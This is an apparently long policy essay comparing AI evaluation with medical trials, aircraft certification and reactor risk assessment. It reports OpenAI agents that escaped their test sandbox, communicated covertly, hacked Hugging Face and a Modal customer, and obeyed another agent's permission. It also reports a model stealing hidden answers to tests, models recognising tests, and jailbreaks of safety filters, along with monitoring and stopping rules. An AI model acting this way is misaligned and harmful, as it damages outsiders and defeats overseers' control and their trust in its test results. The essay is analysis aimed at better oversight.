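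The first signs appeared during training in May and June, when agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet in environments where OpenAI had allowed neither, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team saw instances of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system without realizing that the agents had been using it to communicate. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

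The agents then looked for answers to their tasks on outside services. Over the following days they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, after the agents had also gained control of part of its research infrastructure.

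The evaluation's design contributed to this. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading required more. OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks without a safe exit. Training had also made the problem worse, because agents had sometimes received rewards after breaking out of a task's limits.

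Some agents refused to take part. Another noted in its reasoning that its task did not extend to an outside company, paused, and then went ahead when a second agent gave it permission. In a medical trial, a review board would have decided before the first test who could be exposed.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. It began isolating test environments more strictly, so that a single break-in would not be enough to give access to the internet. It also began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

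OpenAI's new monitoring rules resemble the graded containment of the 1970s. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, they must also do so during all other tool use. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The device rule allows days for a similar decision, which would have been far too slow here.

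OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that they would detect a different one. Also, the alert of 27 June did not stop the evaluation. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because it makes stopping the default when the staff on duty are unsure.

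As in Pennsylvania, the organisation that ran the tests also applied the rules for stopping them. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, examined the agents' behaviour and published their own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That excludes the missed warnings in May and June. Alabama's attorney general has since sent OpenAI a subpoena, but a subpoena can only establish what went wrong after it has happened. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, so better rules at one company would not be enough.

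A regulator could adapt the investigational exemption to such tests. Before an evaluation that combined dangerous skills, reduced safeguards and a possible route to outside systems, the developer would submit its containment plan, its stopping rule and the name of someone with authority to halt the run. Other evaluations would need only the approval of a local committee with some outside members. Developers would object that a 30-day wait slows the tests that reveal dangers, and some might avoid looking for dangers. A permit for a series of similar evaluations would reduce the delay. The permit would also have to cover training, where the trouble at OpenAI began.

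### Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

The UK plans to make gradual introduction part of how it approves medical AI. In September 2026, a commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended that new AI models enter use in stages. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A model would first work under close supervision and tight restrictions, then receive fuller authorisation once it had been safe and performed well in real use.

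According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the first users would be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. They would apply extra risk controls while the manufacturer gathered evidence for full authorisation. The commission also wants wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and the regulator test products together. The MHRA already runs one, the AI Airlock, to find out where current rules work for AI devices and where they need to change (MHRA, *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare*, 2026).

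The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this did not change the law and that the details of many reforms are still to be worked out. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA assesses devices itself instead of relying on outside bodies, but the bill leaves the system's design to later regulations.

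Staged authorisation suits medical AI because a medical product has an intended use, so a hospital knows which errors to look for. For the heart-failure chatbot, the first stage might allow it to answer 200 patients at two hospitals, with a nurse reading every answer before it goes out. In the second stage, the nurse might read only the answers about medicines. At each stage, the manufacturer would have to show that the controls it wanted to remove were no longer catching serious mistakes.

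Hospitals that are ready for AI probably have better records and more staff to check its output, so good results there may not carry over to a hospital that is short of both. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied research to the commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity to monitor AI at the necessary scale. A provisional stage may also last too long, because the manufacturer already has customers and the hospitals have come to depend on the product. The US ban on prolonging a device study is a useful precedent. An authorisation that expired on a fixed date would put the burden on the manufacturer to produce its evidence in time.

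### Whether third parties can consent

A patient at one of these first hospitals is almost a trial participant, but may not have the same rights. Members of the public told the commission that they want to know when AI is part of their care. Being told does not give patients the right to refuse, as consent does. The Health Research Authority (2026), which protects patients in health research, has asked for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. If supervised use is research, it may need ethics review and consent, whereas a hospital that can treat it as ordinary care could expose thousands of people to a product still under evaluation without either.

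Permission from the people put at risk is harder to get outside medicine. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of an evaluation, and OpenAI could not have asked it, because nobody at OpenAI planned to involve it. A developer can get permission from a company whose systems it intends to test, as security firms routinely do, but not from everyone an escaped agent might reach. Vetting users does not solve this either, because users can accept risks for themselves but not for the people who receive their agents' emails or rely on software their agents write.

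Medical law makes an exception to the consent requirement for emergency research. Researchers may test a treatment on unconscious patients if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves may benefit. They must first consult the communities the patients will come from and announce the study publicly. Most third parties in an AI test would not benefit from it. A company whose servers an agent attacks, for example, gains nothing from the attack. The exception therefore does not justify exposing outsiders to the risks of AI tests, but its requirement to consult and inform the public could still apply to AI.

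Gene technology offers a closer precedent. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and residents feared that something might escape. The city council temporarily halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local citizens, most without scientific training, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards beyond those the NIH required, and the city wrote them into law. People who shared the residents' risk were thus able to set conditions on the research, although the residents did not each give consent.

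A city can do this because the people a laboratory puts at risk live nearby. An AI agent with internet access may reach a company on another continent, so the equivalent body would have to be national or international, and the people it represented would have much less in common than the residents of Cambridge. It could still require developers to notify outsiders promptly and compensate them for any damage. Neither notice nor compensation amounts to consent, so tests that might reach outsiders would need stricter containment than tests whose risks fall only on volunteers.

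## Showing that a severe failure is rare: aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars

A trial on a few hundred people will probably reveal a harm that affects one participant in twenty, but it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. Even that rate could be far too high for an airliner or a nuclear reactor, so regulators of these technologies have developed other ways to get the evidence that trials cannot supply.

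### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the true probability is below p, the manufacturer needs so many trials that a product as bad as p would very likely have failed at least once. If "very likely" means 95 per cent, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

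n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of this fraction is about −3. When p is small, the bottom is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. To show that a failure is rarer than one in a thousand, the manufacturer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. To show that it is rarer than one in a million, the manufacturer needs about three million. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or about 4,700 trials for one in a thousand.

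The formula also shows how little a small study can rule out. If a new implant harms none of its first ten patients, the true risk of harm could still be as high as 26 per cent. If the renal denervation catheter killed none of the 141 patients who received it in the pivotal trial, it might still kill one patient in fifty.

The 95 per cent figure means that a product with a failure probability of p would pass the test only one time in twenty, not that the product is 95 per cent likely to be safe. If manufacturers tested 100 products with that failure probability, about five would pass.

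The calculation also relies on assumptions that are hard to meet. The trials have to be independent. If a tester runs the same 100 situations 30 times each, and the product always reacts to a given situation in the same way, the 3,000 trials count as only 100. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they don't if five expert surgeons perform every operation. Finally, testers have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, 3,000 clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000.

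### Test miles and test hours

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

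That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are really 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Measuring the death rate takes longer as the cars become safer, because there are fewer deaths to count. Common harms are much easier to measure. The police and other authorities record about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match that rate, and the fleet could drive that far in a month. But a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since self-driving cars may have different kinds of crashes from human drivers.

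Larger fleets have shortened these times. Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities, passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. But it drove many of those miles while running a commercial service, so they came too late to justify the launch. Waymo also keeps changing its software, and miles driven with an old version count as evidence for the new one only if the change has not made the driving worse.

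Flight-control software has to meet a much stricter target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

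Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, removing five bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If progress had continued at the same pace, reaching the target would have meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

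Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer needs either a billion failure-free hours of testing or strong reasons, before testing begins, to believe that the program is that reliable.

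In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem and noted that fast computers can now simulate very long tests. Their example is a planned British reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may fail at most once in a billion demands. The formula requires three billion simulated emergencies. If each takes one second, 1,000 computers could run them in about five weeks. But the result depends on whether the simulation matches the real plant and whether the program that checks the answers can recognise a wrong one.

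### Hazard categories for aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Under its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the manufacturer lists the ways the aircraft's systems can fail and categorizes each by its worst effects. The category determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The FAA does not expect the manufacturer to fly a new airliner for a billion hours to show that severe failures are rare.

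| Category | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

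The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from dividing an overall safety target among the possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target is less than one accident caused by system failures in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours on average. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a failure exactly at this limit has about a 10 per cent chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With 100 such failures, the fleet would have about ten accidents in that time.

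Manufacturers reach such low probabilities mainly through redundancy. They measure how often individual parts fail, which is feasible because parts fail fairly often, and then design the aircraft so that it crashes only if several parts fail together. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, generally even if the manufacturer calculates that this failure is extremely rare. It treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

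Redundancy protects against parts that wear out, but a mistake in the design may be in every copy. The FAA recognizes that nobody can test a complex system in all its possible states, so it also accepts evidence about the development process, such as records showing that engineers wrote down every requirement, checked that the requirements were complete, and verified that the system met them. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous this process has to be.

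Littlewood and Strigini criticise this solution because, in their view, regulators set a numerical target, concede that nobody can prove it has been met, and then accept weaker evidence. Even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, someone starting from ignorance can give the eleventh only an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it will not meet the target. Some engineers reply that probabilities for design mistakes are meaningless and tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody puts a number on it. They find it discouraging that the industry has collected so little evidence on how well its recommended practices work.

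### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of this evidence depends on the category, which the manufacturer proposes before most of the analysis begins. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

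Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar one and correct it within about four seconds. The rules allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one and to result from a single faulty part, and they require a less detailed analysis of it. In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the limit for the major category would happen about 12 times a year. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but did not change the category.

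On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control and it crashed. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots had followed accepted industry guidelines but were wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. A House of Representatives committee reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, however reliable. The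 redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show too steep an angle.

The FAA still does not think it feasible to calculate the probability that a pilot will make a mistake. Under its 2024 guidance, a manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if it is easy to recognise and does not overload the crew. But the manufacturer should check with pilots and other specialists that this assumption is realistic, if necessary in a simulator. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to make manufacturers document how quickly pilots respond.

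### Fault trees and core damage in reactors

Nuclear regulators face the same shortage of accidents to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is at most one core-damage accident, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 10,000 years of reactor operation (reactor-years). By the rule of 3/p, confirming this from experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and at least five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, but the reactors' designs differed widely, so the average may not apply to any particular reactor.

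Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the risk of an accident from the likelihood of the separate events that would lead to it. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of electricity from the grid, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which safety systems would have to fail before the core is damaged. They then draw a fault tree for each system, which traces its failure back to failures of individual parts. Finally, they add up the estimated frequencies of all the paths to core damage.

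Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators that run its cooling pumps when the grid fails. A generator does not start if its battery is flat, which happens 6 times in 1,000, or if its fuel is blocked, which happens 4 times in 1,000. Either fault is enough, so an engineer adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.01. The pumps lose power only if both generators fail, so the engineer multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gets 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

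The fault tree makes the claim much easier to test. Showing directly that both generators fail together less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials, while showing that one generator fails less than once in 100 attempts takes 299. If the plant starts each of its two generators once a month, it can complete those 299 trials in about 12 years, provided neither generator ever fails.

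The saving depends on the assumption that the two failures are independent. Suppose both generators draw fuel from the same tank, and contaminated fuel accounts for one of the 4 blockages in every 1,000 attempts. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is 11 times the earlier figure. A third generator on the same tank would hardly help, because the same fuel would stop it too. If the grid fails once in 20 years and nothing else can cool the core, the calculated risk of core damage rises from once in 200,000 years to once in about 18,500. This path alone would then take up more than half of the benchmark.

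At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded almost all of the backup generators. The plant's designers had planned for a wave less than half as high. A fault tree that treated the generators as independent would have made losing so many at once look nearly impossible.

Independence is even harder to justify for software. If three programs vote on each output, and each fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on 27 versions of the same program, in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so if one programmer handles an input incorrectly,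 another is likely to do so too.

Testing may not reveal in time that failures in different versions of the software are connected. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million. After 100 years of testing, engineers would probably have seen no joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

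The first large risk assessment of American reactors, led by Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, shows that the method can identify the main sources of risk even when its overall figures deserve little trust. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Critics showed that it had understated the uncertainty of its numbers, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined a small leak with operators' mistakes, when a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling.

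### The safety case

A safety case connects test results, fault trees and process records, each of which supports only part of the claim that a system is safe. British nuclear operators were already preparing safety cases when an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people in July 1988. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every offshore operator be required to produce a safety case, and the government made this law in 1992. Operators, who had mainly had to follow detailed rules, now had to identify the major hazards of their own platforms and show that they had controlled them. Railways and the armed forces also use safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them.

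A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The author divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the main claim. For the two generators, the main claim might be that the reactor will almost never lose its emergency power. One supporting claim is that each generator starts at least 99 times in 100, and the evidence is the monthly test records. Another is that nothing is likely to disable both, and the evidence is that they have separate fuel tanks and stand in separate rooms above the highest expected flood. A reviewer can then challenge each step, for example by asking whether the tests included cold mornings, or who estimated the height of the flood and from how many years of records.

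This makes the operator responsible for finding the dangers as well as controlling them. It also lets the operator choose the argument, and people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case, only about a year earlier, had missed serious dangers, partly because everybody assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. The regulator or an independent reviewer therefore has to look for flaws in the argument, which takes expertise and time.

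Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers should also state how confident they are in the safety argument itself. Suppose a safety case concludes that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true rate is one failure in 10,000 hours. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million per hour, which is 1,000 times the target. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so more precise estimates of how often parts fail would make almost no difference. In such a case, they write, society can keep the system out of use, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict target, at least at first. They think society should openly treat setting a less strict target as a political decision about acceptable risk.

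## What tests of general-purpose models can show

An engineer can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and generators. A general-purpose model has no parts that anyone can test separately in this way, so its developer has to test the whole model and infer from the results how it will behave once millions of people use it.

### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations with a new chatbot, and the chatbot never helps with anything seriously dangerous. By the 3/p rule for trials without a failure, this rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 10 million, the test has about one chance in 1,000 of finding a failure. But if people hold a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, it would fail about 100 times a day. Ruling out a rate that low would require checking about 30 million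 conversations and finding no failures.

Whether 100 failures a day are acceptable depends on what they are. A chatbot that invents a court case 100 times in a billion conversations is very reliable, but nobody should release one that gives 100 people working instructions for a nerve agent in as many conversations.

Developers can learn more from a test by choosing difficult conversations. If the chatbot is 1,000 times as likely to fail in a test conversation as in an ordinary one, 10,000 clean tests rule out ordinary failure rates above 3 in 10 million, or 300 failures a day across a billion conversations. But nobody knows the actual factor. A developer could estimate it by comparing failures in tests with failures in use, but only after release, and it probably differs from one danger to another.

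OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways to measure alignment, the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend: fixed tests like these, monitoring, and adversarial audits. Fixed tests are good for comparing one generation of models with the next and for checking that a fix worked. But they cover only known risks in selected settings, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* points out in its summary of the post.

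### Measuring capability when the model cheats

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Developers then infer what the model could do for someone with a similar task in the real world. This inference fails if the tasks are unrepresentative, the testers don't elicit the model's best performance, or the model gets credit for tasks without doing them.

The research group METR (2026) ran into this last problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, a few weeks before the model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, by giving it more than 100 programming tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.

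GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
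|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these choices is clearly right. A model that steals the answer may or may not be able to do the task, but it has shown that it can find a file somebody tried to hide, which may be the more worrying skill. Excluding the runs where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable.

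METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible judgement, but relying on the trend assumes that the new model resembles its predecessors, which is something a pre-release test is supposed to check.

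OpenAI has since proposed a measure that would avoid this kind of cheating. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants shared safety standards with limits on capability, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better.

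Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. A developer could also lower its figure by training on the test text. A regulator would still have to find out at what perplexity a model becomes able to help with an attack.

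### A trial with 153 novices

Capability evaluations usually test the model alone, but many of the feared harms involve a person using it. A human uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study in a biology laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions or guidance, and had to work out which materials to request. The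 staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

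The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. By the formula used above for hip implants, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, four times as many as took part.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with AI, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves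 less weight than the main result.

Other findings from the study may explain why the benefit was small. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and novices could not tell that they were wrong. About 40 per cent of the people who had the models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

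A developer could not use this trial to argue that a new model is safe. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so the trial may understate how hard a real attempt would be. But it tested novices, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and the companies had released better ones by the time the paper came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

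The trial is more useful as a check on cheaper tests. Some of these models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet they gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. A regulator could commission such a trial every year or two to find out how far to trust the written tests it uses in between.

### Safeguards against people who adapt

For the biology trial, the companies switched off their models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The trial therefore measured what the models could do for a novice, but did not test whether the filters would have stopped a dangerous request.

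A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or that safeguards keep people from using that capability. If experts with good tools cannot get the dangerous result even with the safeguards removed, an attacker's determination matters much less, although somebody may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. An argument from safeguards is harder to support because people adapt to them. For example, a criminal whose request the model refuses will try another wording. Manufacturers testing a heart valve do not have this problem, because blood does not search for the valve's weak point.

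In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to anticipate misuse by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The test measures how often these particular testers succeed with the time and access they have. The developer then infers that other people will not do much better.

Anthropic's tests in early 2025 show how fragile this inference is. The company had invited 183 people to look for a single method that would get past an experimental filter on ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours. Anthropic then opened a newer version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public. Within a week, four of 339 participants had got past all eight levels, one with a single general method. The comparison is imperfect because the filter had changed, but a developer that relied on the first test would have been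 too confident about the second version.

The number of attackers also matters. Suppose one person in 100,000 can find a way around a safeguard. A team of 50 testers with average skill would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about 1,000, any of whom could publish the method. Professional testers are more skilled than the average user, so their chance is higher, but nobody can say by how much.

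OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing fixed tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. This is useful evidence of progress, but it only compares the model with an earlier one and covers only the methods the testers tried. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI acknowledges that the results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a model will fail in use.

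Developers increasingly have to rely on safeguards because their models no longer lack dangerous capabilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI can therefore no longer cite a lack of capability as evidence that the model is harmless in this area.

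### Models that recognise a test

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference only when they measured exhaust while the cars were being driven.

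An AI model can also recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, but a model can learn to do this without anybody intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in artificial situations that resemble tests.

The 3/p rule assumes that trials resemble real use, and evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in one in 100 cases that it thinks are real. In 10,000 tests it will misbehave about ten times, which suggests a rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the real rate. A million tests would give the same wrong rate with a narrower confidence interval, and if the model recognised every test, it would never misbehave in one.

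In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. In June 2026 METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

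A model that recognises a test may behave worse in it than in real work. РБК-Україна reports an OpenAI study of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a test works and what it rewards. Models that metagamed more frequently were more likely to obey warnings in real work than in similar test cases, so the tests made them look worse than they were. This may be because a model treats rules as less important when it takes the situation for a game. A regulator therefore cannot just assume that models behave worse in real work than in tests and add a safety margin.

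Results also vary between tests that seem to measure the same behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the intended victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

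Both results may be correct. OpenAI had started training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and its evaluation tested that kind of situation, so the improvement may not extend to other situations. A result of 0 per cent is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, because after 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A regulator cannot tell from AISI's finding how often the model will attack anyone in real use, but the finding is evidence against any general claim that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authority.

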